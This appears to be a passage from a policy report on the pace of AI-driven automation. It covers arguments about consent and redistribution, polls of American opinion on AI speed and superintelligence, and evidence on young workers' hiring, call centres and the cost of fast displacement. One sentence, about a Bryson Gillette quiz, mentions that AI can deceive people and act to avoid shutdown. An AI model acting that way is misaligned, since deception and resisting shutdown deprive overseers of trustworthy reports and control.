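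The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to deciding when to launch superintelligence by counting years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. For the poor, this assumes that they would receive the new treatments, and Bostrom does not analyse which countries would benefit most.

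### The freedom to adopt

Another argument for rapid deployment, which does not depend on forecasts of output or lifespan, is the liberal view that people may adopt lawful tools without a public vote. A restaurant owner who buys a dishwashing robot and a passenger who chooses a robotaxi are both spending their own money on something lawful. On this view, the dishwasher and the driver may be entitled to help from society, but they have no right to the restaurant's wages or the passenger's fare, and governments should deal with the results through taxes, benefits and retraining. Hoffman's view that the market can choose belongs to this tradition.

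Supporters of rapid deployment can also argue that a restaurant owner who knows her kitchen can judge better than a legislature whether a robot belongs in it, and that if it doesn't, only her restaurant suffers. They can add that rules requiring permission often end up protecting those who already have it. New York began limiting the number of its taxis in 1937, and by 2014 a permit to operate one cost more than a million dollars. Much of the benefit of the limit had gone to permit owners, while many drivers rented their cabs by the shift.

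The economist Noah Smith defends the second half of the argument, that politics should deal with the results, in Noahpinion's *Should robots take our jobs?* Industrial societies adopted the power loom and the harvester rather than refusing them, and became fairer by building unions, welfare states and labour laws to share the gains. Smith writes that "the only way out is through", and thinks societies should do the same with AI by creating new institutions faster.

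Smith concedes that it took centuries to share the gains of industrialisation, and that the struggle consumed "whole lifetimes and whole generations". A displaced driver can reasonably ask for better. Smith also thinks robots are unlikely to take all our jobs, so his optimism applies mainly to a future in which workers still have some power to strike and bargain. The freedom to adopt new technology is easiest to defend when a society can correct bad results later, but full automation might remove the pressure that made governments correct them in the past.

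### Would governments go on sharing?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states educate people and give them rights partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI did all this work, and the state got its revenue from taxing AI companies, a government would lose less by ignoring its people and have less to fear from their protests.

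Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base a similar argument on countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such a government has little financial reason to build schools, since it does not need a skilled population to tax. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still takes people to extract.

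The record of oil states is mixed, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the wealth. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, includes Oman among the resource-rich states where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

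Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. That does not help Mechanize's case much, because a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less reason to fear revolt. Norway is a better precedent. It has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This supports Barnett and colleagues' belief that citizens of rich democracies would be fairly safe.

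Norway has never faced anything like full automation. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Norway's example shows that a democracy can handle a large non-labour income, but not what would happen if almost no income came from labour.

Barnett and colleagues also reply that redistribution already happens on a huge scale, even though the rich have an obvious interest in stopping it. They take this as evidence that the wealthy have only modest political power. Pensioners are perhaps their best example, since they produce little but receive much of the budget in most rich countries. However, pensioners have allies who work, including children who would otherwise have to support them and people who expect to retire themselves. Owners of capital have also benefited from some tax laws. Dorrell cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's finding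 that American taxes add around 25% to the cost of employing people but only about 5% to the cost of equipment and software.

Sharing wealth would become cheaper as output grew, and the owners of the machines might see it as a small price for social peace. Low cost does not guarantee sharing, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded to do much more for their people, but it makes sharing more likely where people can still vote a government out.

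Citizens might keep receiving generous payments while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People could live comfortably and go on voting while officials relied on AI to draft laws and assess policies that no voter could follow. Barnett and colleagues' account of broadly shared wealth does not address this. When Barnett and colleagues launched Mechanize, Kulveit objected that they were pursuing full automation "without having any sensible solution to gradual disempowerment", according to TheZvi. But Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it. Supporters of speed can fairly ask what a slowdown would achieve if no one knows how to use the time.

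On this evidence, large transfers would probably survive the first years of full automation in an established democracy, because voters would demand them and the country could easily afford them. It is much harder to predict whether they would last for decades. The case for rapid deployment depends on their lasting that long, because people who had stopped earning wages could not easily start again.

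### Countries that own little AI

Barnett and colleagues' reassurance is explicitly about citizens of high-income democracies, and most people live elsewhere. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI system has no claim on American taxes. In the comparison with Qatar, she is more like a migrant worker whom the Qataris no longer need than a citizen. Drago and Laine point out that labour-replacing AI would not by itself even out the ownership of capital between countries, and would make it harder for a poor country to catch up through the work and talent of its people.

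Foreign aid at its present rate would not make up for this. In 2024 rich donor countries gave about $210 billion, or a third of one percent of their national income. If their incomes grew tenfold and they gave the same share, their aid would come to about $300 a year for each of the roughly seven billion people elsewhere. That would help the very poorest a great deal, but it would not replace a salary in Manila. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) draws on the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the view that a world in which machines could do all work would need a globally administered basic income. It also notes that no country has permanently adopted a basic income even for its own citizens.

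Supporters of rapid deployment can reply that people can benefit from a technology without owning it. Poor countries did not invent vaccines or mobile phones, but both have greatly improved life there. AI could provide medical advice or teaching at a price that a village could afford. Countries without AI companies would still own land, minerals and sunlight, which would be in demand in a much larger world economy. These are good reasons to expect some gains, especially in health. But someone with no income cannot pay even a low price, and mineral wealth reaches ordinary people only if their government shares it, which Congo's has not. The promise that most people would be better off is therefore fairly credible for the United States or Norway, but much less so for the majority of the world's workers.

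### Why not secure the transfers first?

If so much depends on transfers, a government could arrange them before it allows full automation. *Position* argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their reason to do so. Workers would also have more bargaining power now than after machines had replaced them.

One reply is that nobody can hand out wealth that does not exist yet, and the United States cannot pay every adult $150,000 from today's economy. But it could pass a law now promising every adult an equal share of some fraction of any output above today's level. The law would cost very little until output rose, and it would not require any delay. Norway offers some support for acting later, since it found its main oil reserves in 1969 and did not pay into its fund until 1996. But throughout those years it was a working democracy that still needed its voters' labour.

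A more serious problem is that a later government could repeal the promise. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states would lose their reason to care about citizens, a law passed today would offer limited protection. Giving people shares in AI companies might be safer, because courts and other investors also have an interest in defending property rights, though governments have confiscated property before. This problem also counts against speed, because a promise made after workers have lost their power would be even less reliable than one made while they still have it.

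Supporters of speed can accept such a law and still oppose making deployment wait for it. Legislatures can argue for years, and on Bostrom's view faster progress might have saved people who die in the meantime. Opponents of AI could also block the transfers to block the technology. But AI companies have little reason to campaign for generous transfers if they can go ahead without them. If full automation had to wait for the law, Mechanize and its investors would have a strong interest in getting it passed quickly.

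## What surveys show about public consent

Hoffman expects companies to keep building AI unless large numbers of people say no, and opinion polls are one way to check whether they do. Polls can measure public buy-in, which the Statement on Superintelligence makes a condition for lifting its ban, but they cannot supply consent because answering a poll does not authorise anything. Most of the polls are American. Most ask about the speed or safety of AI, and few ask whether machines should replace workers.

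### Is AI moving too fast?

In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the questions asked by Quinnipiac University, The Economist with YouGov, Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, and AP-NORC, a polling centre linked to the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

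| Poll in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Should companies stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (stop 30%, slow down 47%) |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
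| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI technology "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What should companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development": stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% (stop 12%, slow down 43%) |

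The highest and lowest figures come from Quinnipiac and CBS polls in the same fortnight. Both offered the same four choices, but Quinnipiac added a reason to two of them, letting respondents choose to stop or slow development until someone had evaluated the safety of "powerful" systems. That wording makes keeping the current pace sound like skipping the safety check. Only 14% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to keep the current pace, compared with 37% in the CBS poll, which gave no reason for any choice.

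The Economist's question mentions only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although 21% answered that the pace was about right. AP-NORC and Fox included that answer in their questions, and 27% and 33% chose it, respectively. Fox asked several months before the others. It also asked about the use of AI, so its poll is the only one of the five that comes close to covering deployment.

None of these pollsters tried two wordings on the same sample, so their results can't show exactly how much of the variation comes from the wording. But the margins of error are far too small to explain a 22-point gap. Other polls show the same pattern. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's polls, and thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference. *Voters say go slow on AI development*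 (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox poll that offered voters only two choices. Eight in ten chose a careful approach to manage risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Answers about harm also depend on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. Gallup (2026) asked about AI's effect on society and included the option that it does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52% chose this option and 39% saw more harm than good.

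Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked. The CBS figure of 55% is probably the best guide to how many want companies to slow down. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to do something about it. In the other three polls that published results by party, 54–59% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats.

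These opinions have been fairly stable. In May, four months before Amodei called for pacing, 71% of respondents to The Economist's poll already said AI was moving "too fast" (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

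### Support for building superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its October 2025 statement. It often cites the findings that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence yet, or ever, and that 5% want it as fast as possible. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the description given to respondents, which defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

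Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* explains that the 64% consists of two groups. Thirty per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34% would allow it, but "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", in Bryson Gillette's words. So a little over half of the 64% might accept superintelligence if those conditions were met.

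The 5% said that companies should develop it "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents them as the only supporters of the status quo. But respondents could also say that development should go through normal business processes, which is a fair description of what happens now. Bryson Gillette counts people who gave either answer as "bought in", and they make up 16%. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reaches 95% only by counting everyone who did not pick the fastest option as an opponent of racing, including people who were unsure. Even on the fairer count of 16%, four times as many people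 rejected the current approach as accepted it.

The poll also asked about "expert-level AI", which is closer to a labour-replacing system. Respondents read that it could diagnose patients, write software, teach university courses and run a company's strategy without human guidance. Seventeen per cent said nobody should ever develop it, another 17% supported developing it, and 40% wanted to wait until it was proven controllable and safe. A system could meet that condition and still put millions of people out of work.

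Polls that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement tend to find more support for restrictions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed in June 2026 that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it is controllable. That is 18 points more than the Future of Life Institute found for nearly the same view. Both organisations campaign for restrictions. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias.

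Bryson Gillette's results show signs of the same habit. Sixty-four per cent of respondents supported an immediate pause in advanced AI, but at least as many supported regulating AI like software. More than a quarter must therefore have supported both, although ordinary software needs no regulator's approval before it goes on sale.

In two polls from autumn 2026, most voters opposed superintelligence when asked a yes-or-no question. Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of over 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to ban it and to pause advanced AI until there was a regulator. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building it. The polls differ on how many people would still object if the technology were shown to be safe, but neither found strong public support for building superintelligence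 now.

### Jobs, growth and medicine

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on both. Roughly half or slightly fewer rated innovation and competition with China as highly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But most people also rated economic growth as highly important. Since respondents rated each goal separately, they could support both protecting workers and faster economic growth without saying which should take priority if the two conflict.

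Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he had no way to control it. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought both.

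Someone who expects job losses may still think the gains are worth it. One of the most direct questions about this comes from *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), for which the Pew Research Center asked Americans about machines that could do people's jobs better and more cheaply. Fifty-eight per cent said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses could replace, while 41% said businesses would be justified in replacing workers. But 85% favoured restricting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy work. This rule was more popular even though it would prevent much more automation than most numerical limits, perhaps because the question drew attention to danger rather than cost. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and few office workers then had reason to think a machine could do their jobs.

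*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a more recent survey of 24,493 people in 11 advanced economies: the United States, South Korea and nine European countries, including the United Kingdom, Italy, Poland and the Nordic states. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The paper gives two dates for the fieldwork, spring 2024 and 2024–2025, both well before the safety debate of September 2026.

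The survey also presented several scenarios for how AI at work might affect jobs and profits. Demand for strict regulation was highest when firms cut jobs without making extra profit. It fell sharply when AI created new jobs as well as eliminating others. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios changed opinions across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters.

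These respondents seem to be weighing costs against benefits, as many are more willing to accept job losses if something is gained in return, even if only a firm's profit. This is close to the view of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who object most to automation that puts people out of work and adds little to productivity. Public opinion therefore also depends on whether new jobs will appear, which economists disagree about. If full automation created no new work for people, opposition would probably be strong. But the scenarios described AI in workplaces, not a whole economy without paid work, and such an economy might also make people much richer.

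The Bryson Gillette poll asked about some of those wider gains. It found that 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 70% said the same of faster economic growth. Mass unemployment was a good reason not to develop it, according to 61%. Respondents again rated each reason separately, so the poll doesn't show whether cures would outweigh unemployment if people had to choose.

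Survey questions that mention a drawback of slowing AI usually describe it vaguely. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Respondents might have hesitated more if the question had mentioned a cancer drug arriving five years late. A Blue Rose Research poll made respondents choose between government "help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI" and incentives for American technology companies to keep innovating. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that the case for incentives is failing to persuade people. But neither option would stop firms from replacing workers, so people who chose help may have wanted compensation rather than a slowdown. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 79% were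 concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. A government could address that concern with generous payments, without slowing deployment.

Workers also distinguish between tasks and jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, asked 1,500 American workers about the tasks they do. They welcomed automation for 46% of those tasks, but this does not mean they consent to being replaced. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision. Ognyanova, one of its researchers, concludes that people are somewhat comfortable with a role for AI but object to it making unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives.

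### Who people want to decide

In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should control the future of AI (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, founded the new organisation that commissioned the poll. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) identifies it as Who Decides, a nonprofit that has raised $10 million. Who Decides campaigns for public control of AI, and its poll made that answer easy to give by comparing the public with billionaires.

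Polls that name other decision-makers get different answers. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators were the most popular answers, and the companies building it came fourth. Gallup found that 54% of Americans wanted the US government to write the rules for private AI companies, but a similar share thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules. Many people who prefer the public to billionaires might therefore be content to leave the decision to scientists or a regulator, which would make support for a public vote weaker than the Bores poll suggests.

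People also have little confidence in the institutions that could decide on their behalf. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar scepticism about government policy. In addition, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

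AI also ranked last among the 13 issues that voters in the Bores poll said they cared about. A voter can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate for other reasons, such as taxes or rent. Gioino compares AI with gun control. More than half of Americans want stricter gun laws and close to 90% support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. As long as AI is a low priority for voters, politicians can ignore the majority that wants a slower pace without much fear of losing their seats. An election result would also be weak evidence of whether voters accept labour-replacing AI, because few would have voted on that question. AI could quickly become a higher priority if many people started losing their jobs to it.

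### Use, information and the rest of the world

When polls let people attach conditions, only a minority refuse outright. In a CBS poll, 12% said companies should stop development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted a halt, but only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A company could not fairly cite these results as consent, but they would not justify a permanent ban either.

Widespread use of AI is equally poor evidence of approval, even setting aside the philosophical problems with tacit consent. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, but only 17% were bought in to expert-level AI. Young people may be the clearest example. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters under 30 were more likely to say AI had helped them (45%) than harmed them (28%). Yet people under 30 are more worried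 about AI than people over 60, according to Fortune. A student can find a chatbot useful for coursework and still fear that AI will take the job she is studying for.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* notes that heavy AI users tend to be more optimistic. Using AI may make people more optimistic, or optimists may use it more. If familiarity does increase optimism, opposition could soften as AI spreads, but Pew's figures have hardly changed during three years in which AI became far more common.

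Better information might move opinion in either direction. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 72% of people who scored well in a quiz about AI's present abilities thought companies should never develop superhuman AI or should wait until it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, so people who already saw AI as dangerous had an advantage. Of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

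Experiments are a better test, because researchers can give information to some people and not to others. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes three that she ran with American workers. Learning about automation convinced the workers that it threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Beliefs about jobs may still matter more for opinions on AI itself, as the 11-country survey suggests. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 49% of 1,000 registered voters thought AI would not create more jobs than it eliminated, 27% thought it would, and 24% were unsure. Several years of good or bad employment figures could sway many of those who are unsure.

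Outside rich countries, people are often much more positive about AI. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. These figures probably overstate enthusiasm in poorer countries, because Ipsos surveys people online, and internet users there tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The question was also about products and services, so the answers do not show what people think of AI replacing workers. A shopkeeper in Jakarta who welcomes an app that does her accounts might still object to an American AI system taking her daughter's call-centre job.

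## How fast AI is replacing work, and whether speed changes the harm

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the job losses economists can measure in late 2026 are small. They fall mainly on young people looking for a first job in occupations such as software development and customer service. This weakens the claim that a slowdown is urgent, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if firms began replacing experienced staff quickly. There is also some evidence that the same change does more harm when it comes faster.

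### Jobs that young people did not get

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Using its records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

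Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 for every 110). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by about a third of a percentage point a month. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

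Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. The share of young workers who left or lost their jobs fell, at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. There has been little displacement in the strict sense, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job. A 22-year-old can also choose another career more easily than a 50-year-old can, but other occupations did not hire enough young people to make up for the missing jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2%, while it rose in every older group.

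Nobody has shown how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and remote work. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review of the evidence from a Stanford University institute, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work. But when they adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 and is then hard to distinguish from chance.

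Some evidence also points to AI. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and not in those where they use it as an aid. Neither interest rates nor remote work would explain that pattern. AI probably caused part of the gap, especially since 2024, by which time the models had become much more capable.

European data also show firms hiring less. In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*. Total employment at French firms that use AI intensively, however, does not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Denmark, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* that by late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind the path it was already on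 than employment at firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay more people off. These firms employ too few people to affect total employment in Denmark.

An American study by Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, found by contrast that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, SIEPR reports. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI. The Danish study handles this problem better because it accounts for each firm's earlier growth.

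Unemployment figures show little effect so far. Since 2022, the American unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Vacancies for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that graduates aged 22 to 25 were not significantly more likely to be unemployed in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, than in earlier summers. This held even when they included people who wanted a job but were not searching for one. The finding could fit with the payroll data if graduates who could not find work in exposed occupations took other jobs, perhaps ones they wanted less. The gap between exposed and other occupations is also smaller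 in national surveys than in ADP's records.

All these studies measure the effects of older AI. The Danish firms adopted it in 2023 and were still falling further behind at the end of 2025. If employers respond as slowly to the agents of late 2026, much of the effect will not appear in payrolls until 2028 or later. A regulator who used employment data to limit how fast AI is deployed would be reacting to technology that was two or three years old.

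### Call centres

Call centres are an obvious place to look for AI replacing workers, since a chatbot can handle a whole conversation with a customer. Worldwide, they employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries.

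In the Philippines, however, the outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, after adding about 60,000 that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, even thinks AI is "fueling its expansion".

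Both trends can be real, because firms in rich countries may be giving some calls to chatbots and sending others to countries where wages are lower. The Philippine figure also includes information technology and back-office work, and it stops in 2025. Call-centre workers in Manila have so far been safer than many people predicted, but the worldwide decline gives them some reason to worry.

A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year, which is slower than the 2.7% a year at which workers left disrupted jobs in Lehr and Restrepo's estimate. At this pace, employers could shrink call centres by leaving vacancies unfilled, without dismissing many people. But if a firm closes one large centre, everybody there has to look for work at once, even if the average decline is slow.

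### Forecasts and announced layoffs

The much larger numbers in public debate are mostly forecasts. The consulting firm McKinsey predicts that about 11 million American workers, or 7% of the workforce, may need to change jobs within a decade because of AI (Gonzalez, 2026, *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*). That would average 1.1 million people a year, in a country where employers already lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million a year. A US Senate report cited in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) warned that nearly 100 million American jobs might disappear over a decade. These forecasts differ ninefold, so they are a poor basis for choosing how fast to deploy AI.

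The heads of AI companies have not predicted job losses reliably either. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Altman has since said he had expected AI to displace more workers by now, according to Fairlie and Wu.

Firms' explanations for their own layoffs also need caution. Blaming AI for job cuts makes a chief executive sound forward-looking rather than careless for having hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR reports that some layoffs blamed on AI seem intended to reverse such overhiring or to free up money for investment in AI. When firms cut jobs to fund that investment, AI is a reason for the layoffs even though it isn't doing the work of the people who were laid off. Lists of announced layoffs also leave out the vacancies that firms decide not to fill, where human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident.

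Workers' own accounts are little better as evidence. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had got a promotion related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of the American workforce is about five million people, which is hard to reconcile with the payroll data. The estimate rests on about 40 people's answers, and someone who loses a job often cannot know whether AI was the reason.

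### The same change at two speeds

When demand for an occupation falls, some of its workers can protect their pay by moving to another one. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) studies how much this helps. The benefit depends partly on which other jobs the technology affects. A bookkeeper might easily become a payroll clerk, but if AI takes over payroll too, she has to look for work that uses less of what she knows.

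Fan scored occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need, using an American database of job requirements. Fan then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify which of 19,200 tasks older machines could do and which AI could do. By this classification, AI could do about a third of them, roughly as many as the older machines. Both technologies affect clusters of similar jobs, mostly manual ones for older automation and cognitive ones for AI. Fan used past changes in pay and employment to estimate how readily people move between similar and dissimilar occupations.

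To account for time, Fan added records of how Americans moved between 15 occupation groups from 1976 to 2019. Workers respond very slowly to differences in pay. If pay in one group rises by 10% relative to the others, the flow of workers into it increases by less than 1% in the short run.

Fan first used the model to compare the economy since 1985 with an imagined one in which automation went no further. Automation had opened a pay gap of up to 50% between occupations where machines could do every task and those where they could do none. But because it spread over decades, workers moving between occupations absorbed about two thirds of the changes in demand. The remaining third lowered relative pay, and workers recovered about half of that loss by changing occupation.

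In the second simulation, AI reaches the same scale by 2030. Workers' moves at first absorb less than a third of the change, and they absorb about another third over the following two decades. Changing occupation makes up for only about a third of the lost pay during the transition.

Suppose demand for paralegals falls by 30 points relative to demand for other workers. With gradual automation, their relative pay falls by about 10 points, and they recover about 5 of those by moving. With fast automation, their relative pay initially falls by more than 20 points, and they recover about a third of that, leaving a loss of more than 13. By this rough calculation, the same fall in demand costs them over two and a half times as much early in the fast transition. A 25-year-old paralegal might see pay recover in time to benefit, but a 50-year-old probably would not.

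The two simulations differ in technology as well as speed, but the difference in technology probably explains little of the result. In a version of the model without a timetable, workers recover slightly more of their losses from AI (25%) than from older automation (20%), because cognitive skills are easier to use in other jobs.

Fan's results are better evidence that speed matters than of how much it will matter. The model leaves out unemployment, and including it would probably make fast change look worse. It also leaves out the overall gains from technology, so a paralegal whose pay falls relative to other people's might still become richer. Employment data up to mid-2026 show no sign that AI will match forty years of automation by 2030.

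### What people earn after losing a job

Studies of past layoffs provide more direct evidence on lost pay. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms after years with the same employer. In the long term, these workers lost an average of 25% of their earnings a year. Many had found new jobs, but at lower pay.

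The cost also depends on how many other people are looking for work. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), studied American men who lost stable jobs in mass layoffs. Over the long run, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A sudden wave of layoffs could push unemployment up, so this is probably the best evidence that faster displacement does more harm to each worker. However, recessions reduce demand for most kinds of work, whereas AI might increase demand for some kinds.

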